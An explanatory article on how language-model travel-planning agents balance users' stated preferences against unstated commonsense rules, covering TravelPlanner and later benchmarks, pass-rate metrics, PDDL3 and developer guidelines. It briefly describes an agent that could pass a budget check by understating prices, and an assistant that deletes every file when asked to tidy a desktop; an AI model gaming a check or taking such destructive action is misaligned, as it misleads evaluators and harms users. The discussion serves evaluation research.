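# Commonsense rules and user preferences in plans made by language-model agents

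## Stated preferences and unstated rules in planning tasks

A planning agent is a language model that gathers information, often with tools such as a flight search or a map service, and uses it to make a plan with several steps. People use these agents to arrange trips, organise their days and choose purchases. A good plan meets the requirements the user stated, as well as many the user never mentioned. For example, the hotel should be in the city where the day's activities are, the traveller should get home at the end, and Tuesday's dinner should not be at the same restaurant as Monday's.

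A *stated preference* is anything the user asks of the plan, whether a strict requirement (a budget) or a wish (quiet restaurants). A *commonsense rule* is a requirement the user does not state because any sensible person would assume it.

A stated preference appears in the request, so the model can repeat it and compare it with its draft. A commonsense rule has to come from the model's training or from instructions that the agent's developer wrote in advance. Users can also find it harder to notice when a plan breaks a commonsense rule. If a plan is $200 over budget, the user can point to the sentence in the request that it violates, but a user whose plan includes nowhere to stay on the second night may not notice until that night.

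### A trip to Myrtle Beach

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EVOAGENT*, illustrate their planning method with a short request for a holiday in Myrtle Beach, a seaside town in South Carolina. The user asks for four things:

- a trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach
- three days, from March 13 to March 15, 2022
- a total cost within $1,400
- lodging that accepts pets, which the user calls vital

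The user leaves more requirements unstated than stated. The request does not mention transport to and from Myrtle Beach, meals, a bed on both nights, or the need for the restaurants to be real.

The first agent's draft of day one includes lunch at a restaurant called Exotic India, a visit to the SkyWheel (a Ferris wheel) and a place to sleep. It has no transport, breakfast or dinner, and nothing in it indicates that the room accepts pets. Yuan and colleagues' method then generates additional agents, one for lodging and one for transport, and merges the results. The merged day has a flight, breakfast, lunch, the SkyWheel and a pet-friendly apartment, but still no dinner. The apartment satisfies a stated preference, while the flight satisfies the commonsense rule that a traveler has to get to Myrtle Beach before spending a day there.

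### The TravelPlanner benchmark

Most of the evidence on how agents handle the two kinds of requirement comes from one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests much like the one above, split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Three-day trips go to one city, five-day trips to two cities in the same state and seven-day trips to three.

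Requests for each trip length have three levels of difficulty. Easy requests have one traveller and a budget. Medium requests have two to eight travellers, a budget and one requirement about cuisine, room type or room rules. For hard requests, Xie and colleagues added three requirements to the budget, drawn from the same categories plus transport. The Myrtle Beach request has only one traveller, but its budget and rule about pets match the constraints of a medium task.

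The agent works from a closed database instead of the live internet. The database has about four million entries, nearly all of them flights, and the agent searches it with six tools that cover cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and lodging. The data never change, so two agents tested a year apart get the same prices. Some of the data are artificial, because Xie and colleagues took restaurants from a Zomato dataset and rooms from an Airbnb one, then assigned both to cities at random. This, rather than a lapse of common sense, is presumably why the first draft for Myrtle Beach included a "Cozy Brooklyn Room".

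Every request has at least one plan that satisfies both the commonsense rules and the user's requirements. Twenty graduate students wrote a reference plan for each request, taking about 12 minutes per plan, and Xie and colleagues accepted only plans that passed every check in their scoring script. They then reset each budget based on the cost of the reference plan, because the initial budgets might have been too generous. This matters for any claim about a trade-off (a change that raises the score on one kind of requirement and lowers it on the other), because an agent never has to give up common sense to please the user on these tasks, although the tight budgets may leave few plans that do both.

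The script checks eight commonsense rules and five *hard constraints*, which is TravelPlanner's name for stated preferences that a program can check.

| Kind | Check | What it requires | In the Myrtle Beach trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within Sandbox | Every detail comes from the database | A real flight number, a listed restaurant |
| Commonsense | Complete Information | No key item is missing | Transport, meals and a bed for both nights |
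| Commonsense | Within Current City | Activities are in that day's city | Sights in Myrtle Beach, not in the next town |
| Commonsense | Reasonable City Route | Changes of city make sense | Washington to Myrtle Beach and back |
| Commonsense | Diverse Restaurants | No restaurant appears twice | One meal at Exotic India |
| Commonsense | Diverse Attractions | No attraction appears twice | One ride on the SkyWheel |
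| Commonsense | Non-conflicting Transportation | Means of transport fit together | No flight out followed by a drive home in one's own car |
| Commonsense | Minimum Nights Stay | The stay meets the lodging's minimum | A room that accepts two-night bookings |
| Hard constraint | Budget | Total cost stays under the limit | $1,400 |
| Hard constraint | Room Rule | Lodging permits parties, smoking, children under 10, pets or visitors, as requested | Pets |
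| Hard constraint | Room Type | Entire, private or shared room, or anything but shared | Not requested |
| Hard constraint | Cuisine | Chinese, American, Italian, Mexican, Indian, Mediterranean or French food | Not requested |
| Hard constraint | Transportation | No flights, or no self-driving | Not requested |

All eight commonsense rules apply to every task, while the hard constraints vary with the request. The five hard constraints do not include the cities and dates, even though the user states them. Xie and colleagues built each request around these details. The benchmark also contains what they call environment constraints, such as a pair of cities with no flight between them. It does not score these separately, because an agent that encounters one tends to invent a flight or leave a gap, and so fails the Within Sandbox or Complete Information rule.

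"Commonsense" is a loose label for the first eight rules. Within Sandbox tests whether the agent fabricated anything, and Minimum Nights Stay depends on a figure that the agent has to look up in the listing. The rule against repeating restaurants might not suit a traveller who would happily eat at a favourite one twice. Xie and colleagues concede that the list reflects their own consensus and that people define common sense differently.

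The list is also short, with only eight rules. None of them checks whether a pet can board the plane, though a user who insists on pet-friendly lodging is presumably bringing one. None compares a flight's landing time with the breakfast that follows it. *TREK* (2026), which introduces a newer travel benchmark, adds that TravelPlanner does not evaluate implicit preferences, meaning things a particular user would want but hasn't stated.

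Developers sometimes include these rules in the model's prompt. In their plainest prompt, Xie and colleagues instruct the model to take all its information from the data provided, which is the Within Sandbox rule, and to keep the details in line with common sense. For two of their more elaborate strategies, they also tell it that meals and attractions should be diverse. "Unstated" therefore means unstated by the user. Developers spell out more of the rules in some experiments than in others, and a comparison between two agents can be misleading if their prompts differ in this way.

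TravelPlanner has two modes. In *two-stage* mode, the agent starts with only the request, has up to 30 steps to search and take notes, and then writes the plan. In *sole-planning* mode, Xie and colleagues fix the destination cities in advance and give the agent the relevant flights, restaurants and rooms as text, so it does no searching. Two-stage mode tests search and planning together, while sole-planning mode tests only planning, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which mode was used.

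### Scores in 2024 and since

Xie and colleagues report the *delivery rate*, which is the share of tasks for which the agent produces a finished plan. They also report the *micro pass rate*, the share of all individual checks that the plans pass, and the *macro pass rate*, the share of plans that pass every check of one kind. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that pass every check of both kinds. The table below shows how GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model they tried, scored on the 1,000 test tasks. The last row is for a simple program that looks for the cheapest option without using a language model.

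| Test set, 2024 (%) | Delivery | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, two-stage | 93.1 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | 100 | 80.6 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
| Cheapest-option program | 100 | 72.0 | 0 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 0 |

No other model completed a single task in two-stage mode. The cheapest-option program in the bottom row beat GPT-4-Turbo on hard constraints in both modes, though it is too simple to represent what a user wants. None of its plans satisfied all eight commonsense rules. A procedure that always picks the cheapest restaurant, for example, will probably pick the same one repeatedly. A planner can therefore do better on hard constraints and still break at least one commonsense rule in every plan.

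Much of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's two rows comes from poor searching. On three-day trips the agent recorded an average of 0.7 flight searches in its notes, where the reference plans needed two. Short of facts, it made details up or left them out. It passed Within Sandbox on 31 to 37% of two-stage tasks, depending on difficulty, and on 72 to 79% of sole-planning tasks. A low commonsense score in two-stage mode is therefore partly a record of searches the agent never made. (One rule went the other way, for no obvious reason: on hard tasks GPT-4-Turbo respected minimum stays 51% of the time when it searched for itself and 30% of the time when it had the information in front of it.)

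In the results for single checks, stated preferences are not consistently easier or harder to satisfy than unstated rules. In sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction and chose a reasonable route in over 99% of plans. Its lowest pass rates were on Minimum Nights Stay (29 to 37% of tasks) and Budget (25 to 37%). The user states the budget but says nothing about minimum stays. Xie and colleagues point out that both checks are global, meaning the agent has to foresee how a current choice will affect the rest of the trip. To show that a model favours stated preferences over unstated rules, a study has to separate that effect from differences in how hard the checks are.

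These scores are out of date. The best systems now pass at least 95% of tasks in sole-planning mode. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% on the validation set and 99.9% on the test set, using a program that checks each draft and feeds the violations back to the model. (This paper also uses the term "two-stage approach", but for handing the tasks the first model failed to a second, stronger model.) For agents that do their own searching, the best result appears to be 91.67% on the validation set, reported in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026). A newer model alone does not reach these scores. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.2% for a plain agent that alternates reasoning and actions on Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and 61.7% for its own method on the same model.

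EvoAgent, the method behind the Myrtle Beach example, dates from when scores were still low. A developer can increase its number of *iterations* (rounds of revising an existing plan) and its *population size* (the number of new agents it generates in each iteration). Yuan and colleagues reported that as both increased, the travel plans matched the user's preferences better but followed the commonsense rules less closely.

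## Sorting the requirements and deciding which give way

The commonsense score that fell in Yuan and colleagues' experiment combines eight rules. A plan can lose points for stranding the traveller, scheduling lunch at the same café two days in a row, or including a restaurant that is missing from a database. Only some of these failures would ruin a trip, and the user might have agreed to others, so it makes sense to sort the rules before counting violations.

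### Feasibility rules, customs and test artefacts

If a plan breaks a *feasibility rule*, the traveller cannot carry it out. For example, nobody can visit a museum in Washington on an afternoon they spend in Myrtle Beach. A *custom* is a habit that most people share, such as eating somewhere new each night. The trip still works without it, and the user may waive it. A *test artefact* is a requirement that exists only because a benchmark needs it for automatic scoring. TravelPlanner's eight rules sort as follows.

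| Rule | Placement | Reason | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Current City | Feasibility | A traveller cannot be in two cities at once | Never, though a day trip changes which city is the day's city |
| Reasonable City Route | Feasibility, except for the return home | Each change of city needs a possible journey | The user is moving house and wants a one-way trip |
| Non-conflicting Transportation | Feasibility | A car driven out has to come back | The car is a one-way rental |
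| Minimum Nights Stay | Feasibility | The host can refuse a shorter booking | The host agrees to an exception |
| Complete Information | Feasibility for transport and beds, custom for meals | A traveller without a bed is stranded | The user is staying with friends |
| Diverse Restaurants | Custom | Repeating a restaurant is possible, and some people like it | The user asks for a repeat |
| Diverse Attractions | Custom | The same holds for a beach or a museum | The user asks for a repeat |
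| Within Sandbox | Test artefact | The check compares the plan with a database, not with the world | The agent works from live data |

An agent can set aside a feasibility rule if the facts of the trip make it inapplicable, but not just because the user wants it to. The rule against combining a flight with self-driving assumes that the car belongs to the traveller and has to come home, so it doesn't apply to someone who is delivering the car to a daughter in Myrtle Beach. The user can't waive Minimum Nights Stay, even if it looks like a technicality, because the host sets that condition.

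Complete Information is harder to place because it covers items of very different importance. These include accommodation, without which the traveller is stranded, and breakfast, which they can find for themselves. Within Sandbox is also hard to place. Xie and colleagues wrote it to catch invented items, which is a matter of feasibility because nobody can board an invented flight, but a real restaurant missing from the database also fails the check. For an agent that works with live data, the equivalent rule is that every item exists and is available on the day.

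*TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of trips in China, sorts the rules differently, putting Within Sandbox under feasibility with Complete Information. This is easier to defend for its data, which come from real sources and include 89,224 hotels and 422,120 restaurants in 40 cities. A hotel missing from that list is more likely to be made up, although the list also leaves out hotels and restaurants with no price or rating.

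Shen and colleagues put the two rules against repetition under a separate heading, rationality, along with visit lengths, efficient routes, meal prices and the budget. When they asked GPT-4o for a plan directly, it passed every feasibility check on 96.6% of 703 tasks, but every rationality check on only 22.6%. A single pooled score would have hidden that nearly all the failures were in rationality. However, the rationality heading combines customs with the user's stated budget, so a study that looks for a trade-off between stated preferences and commonsense rules would have to separate them.

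### Criticisms of TravelPlanner's common sense

Xie and colleagues admit that their rules rest on their own consensus, and they invite others to add to the list. *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) adds three: meals must be at least four hours apart, no event may appear twice, and each day's list of stops must start and end at the lodging, except on the day of departure. The first two are customs, and a traveler might well want to break the second to attend both days of a music festival. The third is mostly a matter of format, but it also requires enough time between landing and checking in, which is a feasibility rule.

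Chaudhuri and colleagues' more serious objection is to TravelPlanner's data. They point out that the benchmark assigns New York lodgings to 312 cities, which appears to be all of them, since TravelPlanner's city search has 312 entries. An agent that rejects a Myrtle Beach listing because the room is in Brooklyn is correct, but it has to book such a room to pass. In *Personal Large Language Model Agents*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of restaurants and lodgings with anonymous ones so that the mismatches would not bias their models.

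Every agent gets the same misplaced lodgings, so they probably don't explain why one setting of EvoAgent scores differently from another. But because of them, the score measures whether a plan is consistent with an invented geography, which is related to common sense about real travel but not the same.

A plan can also follow the rules and still have problems that travellers notice. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents, and had the travellers try two AI planning tools. One traveller who had expressed only a general interest in museums objected to an itinerary with four museum visits in three days. That itinerary would pass the Diverse Attractions rule if the four museums were different.

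Two of the other travellers were returning to cities they knew. One wanted to revisit familiar places and the other wanted to avoid them, so they reacted in opposite ways when the tools recommended such places. The sample is small, and the repeats were across trips rather than within one, but these reactions support treating variety as a custom rather than a rule for everyone.

### Requirements and soft preferences

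In ordinary speech, a preference ranks things that are all acceptable. Someone who prefers a quiet hotel will still sleep in a noisy one. But TravelPlanner's hard constraints are pass-or-fail requirements, which rule out some plans and don't rank the rest. With a budget of $1,400, a $900 plan scores the same as a $1,399 plan, and a $1,401 plan fails. When Yuan and colleagues write that plans moved toward the user's preferences, they mean requirements of this kind. Their result is about two sets of pass-or-fail checks, and it doesn't show whether the plans became more pleasant for the user.

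Later benchmarks add *soft preferences*, which make a plan better or worse without making it unacceptable. Many are unstated, like commonsense rules, but they depend on the particular user. Singh and colleagues give the example of a traveller who writes "Charlie is coming". An agent can work out that the lodging must accept pets only if it knows that Charlie is the user's dog, which it can't learn from general common sense.

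Singh and colleagues' benchmark, TravelPlanner+, adds user profiles to TravelPlanner's requests. GPT-4 generated the profiles, which include hobbies, favourite food and travel style, and people checked them. When a language model compared plans made with and without a profile, it preferred those made with one up to 87.3% of the time on the test set.

The personal plans generally did worse on TravelPlanner's own checks, and Singh and colleagues describe the decline as slight. For Llama-3-8B, asked for a plan directly, that is fair for the commonsense micro pass rate, which fell from 76.5% to 73.2% on the validation set, but less fair for the hard-constraint rate, which fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. Attending to the profile seems to have hurt this model's handling of the user's explicit requests more than its handling of unstated commonsense rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo's hard-constraint rate instead rose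 from 20.2% to 24.1%, while its commonsense rate fell from 67.2% to 65.7%. Both changes are in the same direction as in the EvoAgent result, but the commonsense rate fell by only 1.5 points.

The judge's verdicts are also somewhat suspect. In one case it favoured a personal plan because the plan suited the traveller's taste for European cities, although TravelPlanner only covers trips within the United States.

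Other benchmarks get soft preferences from different places:

- Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, add real reviews from Google Local to TravelPlanner's data. Their system checks the explicit constraints and models the implicit preferences separately, then uses a numerical solver to look for a plan that satisfies both.
- Shen and colleagues have language models compare each plan with a real itinerary, and also train a separate model to judge how well a plan fits the request.
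- *Trip+* (2026) takes soft preferences from a traveller's profile and scores each as 1, 0.5 or 0, using rules that the agent cannot see. A budget the user states is a hard limit, but a price range that appears only in the profile is not.
- *GroupTravelBench* (2026) grades the wishes of people travelling together as must, prefer, avoid or reject. In 77.4% of its 650 tasks, at least one person wants something that another wants to avoid.

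*Trip+* treats budgets in a way that would suit other requirements too. The same $1,400 can be a limit or a hint, depending on whether the user stated it, and an agent that treats every hint as a limit will soon run out of acceptable plans. *TravelEval* (2026) reports that current models struggle to handle hard constraints, complex preferences and the user's experience of the trip at the same time.

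### Hard and soft constraints in planning theory

Researchers in automated planning had a notation for this distinction long before language models made travel plans. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal language for describing a planning problem to a program. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed its third version, PDDL3, for a planning competition in 2006. In PDDL3, a plan that breaks a hard constraint is not a valid plan at all. A plan that breaks a soft constraint (PDDL3's term is "preference") is still valid, but the violation can add to its cost. Here is one rule of each kind:

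```
(:constraints (and
  (always (forall (?a - activity ?c - city)
    (imply (and (doing ?a) (located ?a ?c))
           (in-city ?c))))
  (forall (?r - restaurant)
    (preference variety
      (at-most-once (dining-at ?r))))))

(:metric minimize (* 8 (is-violated variety)))
```

The block that starts with "always" is the feasibility rule about cities. At every moment of the plan, the traveller must be in the same city as any activity they are doing. The next block is the custom about restaurants, and the word "preference" makes it soft in PDDL3. The last line adds 8 to the cost of the plan for each restaurant that the traveller visits more than once. Whoever writes the problem must first decide which rules belong in which block, because PDDL3 does not determine this.

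### What to do when a preference and a rule collide

A developer has roughly four options:

- The rule always holds, whatever the user asks.
- The rule holds unless the user explicitly sets it aside.
- Every broken rule and every missed wish has a cost, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest total.
- The requirements have a strict order, and the agent considers a lower one only when choosing among plans that do equally well on everything above it.

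For feasibility rules, only the first option is sensible, and human travel agents already follow it. One told Sun and colleagues that when clients want to go to the Maldives but have only four days, she tells them they can't, however keen they are, because the journey alone takes days. But applying the same policy to customs would mean overruling people about their own holidays.

An explicit override suits customs because a custom usually exists only to please the user. But an override can be hard to recognise. "We love Indian food" does not waive the rule against repeated restaurants, while "dinner at Exotic India every night" does. Ranking every stated preference above every custom would miss this difference. Even a passing remark would then outrank the user's likely wish for variety, which is close to what happened to the traveller given four museums in three days.

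Weights work best among soft preferences, where trading a little of one thing for more of another is normal. They are risky for feasibility rules, since enough small wishes could outweigh the penalty for a missing bed. So a developer probably needs to treat feasibility rules as hard constraints, treat customs as defaults that the user can override, and use weights for the rest. Test artefacts belong in the scoring script and shouldn't influence a deployed agent's plans.

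Agents don't reliably follow a priority even when the user's wording implies one. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) tested this by using TravelPlanner's data and adding "if possible" wishes, such as eating a certain cuisine a given number of times or choosing restaurants above a certain rating. In 134 scenarios, the wish could conflict with the budget. The budget is a limit, so the words "if possible" make it clear enough that the wish should give way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless often favoured the newly added wish over the budget.

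Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiment tests conflicts between stated preferences, so it doesn't show what happens when a preference conflicts with an unstated rule. But it does show that a model can follow the newer request instead of the more important one. An ordinary pass rate wouldn't reveal this, because a plan that stays within the budget but ignores the wish passes one of two constraints, and so does a plan that does the reverse.

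### What model developers publish about implicit standards

The companies that train the models also publish guidance on how a model should handle what a request leaves out. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to attend to "background desiderata", the "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to", including ones the user might not mention even if asked. In their example, a user who wants a bug fixed probably also wants the code to stay in the same language. They want the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally".

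A principle in the same document that bears on customs is that users have a right to make decisions within their own purview, so the model can voice a concern but should then do as they wish. Elsewhere, Askell and Carlsmith rank four broad properties, with safety first and helpfulness last, and describe the priority as "holistic rather than strict". Higher considerations should generally dominate, but lower ones should do more than break ties. Although that ranking isn't about itineraries, it is an example of a developer choosing something between weights and a strict order.

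OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has models follow relevant social norms by default and includes guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants.

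The word "default" matters because in the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users or developers could override user-level and guideline-level defaults but not root-level rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so a social norm presumably still gives way when the user asks for something else. That would match the explicit override for customs.

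The 2025 version also gives a good example of an unstated rule that should hold. A user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. This meets the literal request, but hardly anyone would think to add that they wanted to keep their work.

### The same restaurant every night

Suppose the Myrtle Beach traveller adds to the request, "I want dinner at Exotic India every night." The trip has two nights, March 13 and 14.

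With an explicit override of the rule against repeated restaurants, the agent books both dinners at Exotic India, as the user asked. Without it, the agent would book one of them somewhere else, and the user would be right to complain, since nothing prevents a second dinner there and nobody else is affected. The override should cover only what the user requested. The first draft of the plan also had lunch at Exotic India on day one, but the user asked only about dinners, so the agent should move lunch to another restaurant. It also has no reason to schedule the SkyWheel twice.

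A weighted compromise gives odder results. If a repeated restaurant carries the penalty of 8 from the PDDL3 example, and each dinner that isn't at Exotic India carries a penalty of 5, the agent's answer depends on the length of the trip. On the two-night trip, one dinner elsewhere adds 5 and the repeat adds 8, so the agent refuses the request. On a six-night trip, avoiding the repeat means five dinners elsewhere, which add 25, so the agent agrees. The user would struggle to guess why the same request got a different answer.

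A feasibility rule can still override the request. The second dinner falls on Monday, March 14, 2022, so it cannot happen at Exotic India if the restaurant closes on Mondays. The agent should then choose another restaurant and tell the user. Askell and Carlsmith say a model should avoid delivering a watered-down version of a task without an explanation. If two dinners at Exotic India would take the trip over $1,400, two stated preferences conflict. Common sense doesn't settle which matters more, so the user has to say.

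On TravelPlanner, a plan with both dinners at Exotic India would fail, because the Diverse Restaurants rule applies to every task. No task in the benchmark makes such a request, so a drop in commonsense scores can't be explained by agents obeying users who waived a custom. With real users it could be, so an evaluator would have to note each waiver and skip the corresponding check. Otherwise, an agent that did what the user asked would get a lower commonsense score than one that ignored the request.

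## Scoring preferences and commonsense separately

An evaluator who has sorted the rules still has to turn hundreds of individual checks into scores. The same change to an agent can lower TravelPlanner's micro pass rate and leave its macro pass rate where it was. In the definitions that Xie and colleagues give, "checks" means either the commonsense rules or the hard constraints that apply to a plan:

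```
                    checks passed, added up over all plans
micro pass rate  =  ------------------------------------------
                    checks that apply, added up over all plans

                    plans that pass every check
macro pass rate  =  ---------------------------
                    all plans
```

### What the two pass rates measure

Suppose an agent writes ten plans, and the plans break the eight commonsense rules in one of three ways:

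| Ten invented plans | Checks passed | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plan breaks one rule | 70 of 80 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Two plans break five rules each, eight are perfect | 70 of 80 | 87.5% | 80% |
| Each plan breaks four rules | 40 of 80 | 50% | 0% |

The first two agents commit the same number of violations, so they have the same micro rate. Their macro rates differ because the second agent's violations are concentrated in two plans. The third agent breaks four times as many rules as the first, but both have a macro rate of zero, which can't fall further. In older experiments by Xie and colleagues, four of the five agents tested in two-stage mode also had a commonsense macro rate of 0% on the validation set, so a macro score could not have shown any decline in them.

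In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) gave a planner based on GPT-4o a loop that revises each draft to fit the budget. The agent delivered every plan both with and without the loop. With the loop, the hard-constraint macro rate rose from 50% to 60% and the final pass rate from 25% to 35%, while the commonsense macro rate stayed at 35% and the commonsense micro rate fell from 88.875% to 81.125%.

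Those two micro rates equal 711 and 649 passes out of 800, which fits 100 plans with eight checks each. If so, violations rose from 89 before the loop to 151 after it, but they were confined to 65 plans each time, so the average faulty plan went from 1.4 violations to 2.3. The loop therefore looks like a trade-off by the micro rate, but like an improvement with no loss on commonsense by the macro rate. The extra violations would matter to a user who repairs plans by hand, but not to one who discards any faulty plan.

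The number of hard constraints varies with the request. A hard request has four and an easy request has one, so a hard request counts four times as much in the micro rate. An agent that satisfies five easy requests and fails every constraint in five hard ones passes 5 of 25 checks, which gives a micro rate of 20% and a macro rate of 50%. *Trip+* computes the share of hard constraints that each plan satisfies, and averaging those shares over the ten plans would also give 50%.

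The commonsense macro rate can never exceed the micro rate, because every plan is scored on the same eight checks. Comparing the two is a quick way to catch errors in published tables. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) lists a commonsense micro rate of 48.33% and a macro rate of 88.54% for ATLAS, a system introduced in *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). If 88.54% of the plans passed all eight checks, at least 88.54% of the checks passed, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

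### Undelivered plans

When an agent fails to produce a plan, TravelPlanner keeps the task in the denominator and counts all its checks as failed, which lowers the agent's commonsense score. The effect shows in the validation results for the five two-stage agents that Xie and colleagues tested. Delivery ranged from 8.9% to 89.4%, and the commonsense micro rate from 5.9% to 61.1%. Dividing each agent's commonsense rate by its delivery rate gives between 61% and 68%. The weakest agent delivered very few plans, but those were about as sensible as the other agents' plans.

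A change in delivery moves both scores in the same direction, but not by the same number of points, because delivered plans tend to pass more of their commonsense checks than of their hard constraints. It can therefore create the appearance of a trade-off or hide a real one, as in these two invented experiments, where every request has the same number of hard constraints:

| Setting | Delivery | Commonsense, delivered plans | Commonsense, reported | Hard, delivered plans | Hard, reported |
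|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A, before | 100% | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Experiment A, after | 90% | 70% | 63% | 30% | 27% |
| Experiment B, before | 80% | 75% | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| Experiment B, after | 100% | 65% | 65% | 30% | 30% |

In experiment A, the agent's delivered plans follow the commonsense rules exactly as well as before, even though its reported commonsense score falls by seven points and its preference score rises by seven. In experiment B, the delivered plans break more rules than before, but both reported scores rise.

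Dividing each reported rate by the delivery rate gives the score for delivered plans. The result is exact for the commonsense rates and the hard macro rate, but approximate for the hard micro rate, because the undelivered plans may belong to requests with more constraints than average.

The corrected scores can still mislead if the agent gives up on difficult requests in one setting but attempts them in the other. Its plans in the first setting will then look better just because they were easier to write. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only the requests for which the agent delivered a plan in both settings.

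### Hard constraints that depend on commonsense checks

The scoring script also links TravelPlanner's two scores. According to Bui and colleagues, a plan automatically fails on hard constraints if it fails Complete Information or Within Sandbox. This is because the script calculates a trip's cost from prices in the database, and an invented restaurant has no price there.

Xie and colleagues' results for single checks fit this description. In both modes and at every level of difficulty, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate on each hard constraint is below its pass rate on Within Sandbox. The two rates are closest for the transport constraint on hard tasks in sole-planning mode, at 77.5% against 79.3%. In two-stage mode, the same rates on hard tasks were 18.6% for the transport constraint and 33.9% for Within Sandbox. The transport rate probably fell so far because most of the agent's plans contained an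 invented or missing item and so got no credit for their transport, not because the agent had become that much worse at avoiding flights when asked to.

Because of this link, an agent can raise its hard-constraint score without getting any better at following the user's requests. Suppose it writes 100 plans, each with a budget as the only hard constraint, and 60% of its plans stay within budget whether or not they contain invented items. If 50 plans contain an invented item, only the other 50 can earn credit, and the hard-constraint score is 30%. A new prompt reduces the number with invented items to 20, and the score rises to 48%. If the same prompt also makes the agent repeat a restaurant in 50 plans, commonsense violations rise from 50 to 70, and the micro rate falls from 93.75% to 91.25%. The agent has exchanged one commonsense fault for another and handles budgets as it did before, but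 the scores look like a trade-off between preferences and common sense.

More often, the link hides a trade-off, because a rise in invented items lowers both scores at once.

Removing the link would create a different problem. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaTravel*, present a benchmark covering ten Chinese cities, in which the agent writes down the price and time of each activity. To check a limit on dining expenses, a program adds up the prices written in the plan. An agent could therefore satisfy the budget by understating what dinner costs. The benchmark has 25 *environmental constraints*, which are checks on whether the plan is true to its database and possible to carry out, and a false price fails one of them. Shao and colleagues use these checks in a score called the conditional logical pass rate, or C-LPR ("logical constraints" is their term for the user's requirements):

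```
          requirements satisfied, in plans that pass every environmental check
C-LPR  =  --------------------------------------------------------------------
          requirements stated, added up over all plans
```

An agent that reports false prices gets no credit under this score for staying within budget, so C-LPR is a good measure of how useful the plans are. It is less suitable for detecting a trade-off. Despite its name, it is not a conditional rate in the statistical sense, because the denominator includes plans that failed the environmental checks. Suppose 80 of 100 plans are feasible and satisfy half of their requirements, which gives a C-LPR of 40%. After a change, only 50 are feasible, but these satisfy 80% of their requirements. The C-LPR is still 40%, even though the agent got better at satisfying preferences and worse at producing feasible plans.

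To see the gain, the evaluator has to divide by only the requirements in feasible plans, which gives 50% before the change and 80% after. This rate needs the same precaution as the rate for delivered plans. If the 50 plans that remained feasible were for the easiest requests, part of the rise comes from the choice of requests, so the evaluator should compare only requests where the plans before and after the change were both feasible.

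Only feasibility rules should decide which plans count here, since a traveller can still follow a plan that breaks a custom.

### Results for each rule

A score for common sense or for preferences depends on which rules the evaluator assigns to each, and researchers classify some rules differently. Xie and colleagues count a lodging's minimum stay as common sense. Choi and colleagues divide constraints into explicit and implicit ones, and suggest that minimum stays can go with the explicit ones, alongside the budget, because the agent reads them in its search results. A change that made an agent better at budgets and worse at minimum stays would therefore be a trade-off between the two kinds of requirement under the first scheme, but a shift within one kind under the second.

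A table with one row per rule lets the reader regroup the results under either scheme. It also shows differences on individual rules that a total hides. In Xie and colleagues' results, GPT-4-Turbo's commonsense micro rate was about 17 points higher in sole-planning mode than in two-stage mode, but on medium tasks, the share of plans with non-conflicting transport was lower in sole-planning mode, at 56.5% compared with 73.3%.

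### Error bars and paired comparisons

A test on 180 requests produces 1,440 commonsense checks, but they aren't independent. An agent that confuses two cities may fail the route, current-city and minimum-stay rules with a single mistake. Treating the checks as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly checks in the same plan go together. With eight checks per plan and an average correlation *r* between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 7*r*). For a micro rate of 80% on 180 plans, the 95% interval would be:

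- ±2.1 points if the checks were independent
- ±3.2 points with a correlation of 0.2
- ±5.8 points if every plan either passed or failed all eight checks together

A bootstrap accounts for *r* without the evaluator having to estimate it. The evaluator draws 180 plans at random from the 180, allowing repeats, keeps all of each plan's checks together, and recalculates the score. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval.

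Scores also vary from run to run. Bui and colleagues trained and tested a rival system, DeepTravel, four times with the same model, data and tools but different random seeds. Its final pass rate on the test set ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%. A developer who compared one run before a change with one run after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the change. Bui and colleagues' own system varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.48 points against DeepTravel's 7.18, so the number of runs an experiment needs depends on the agent.

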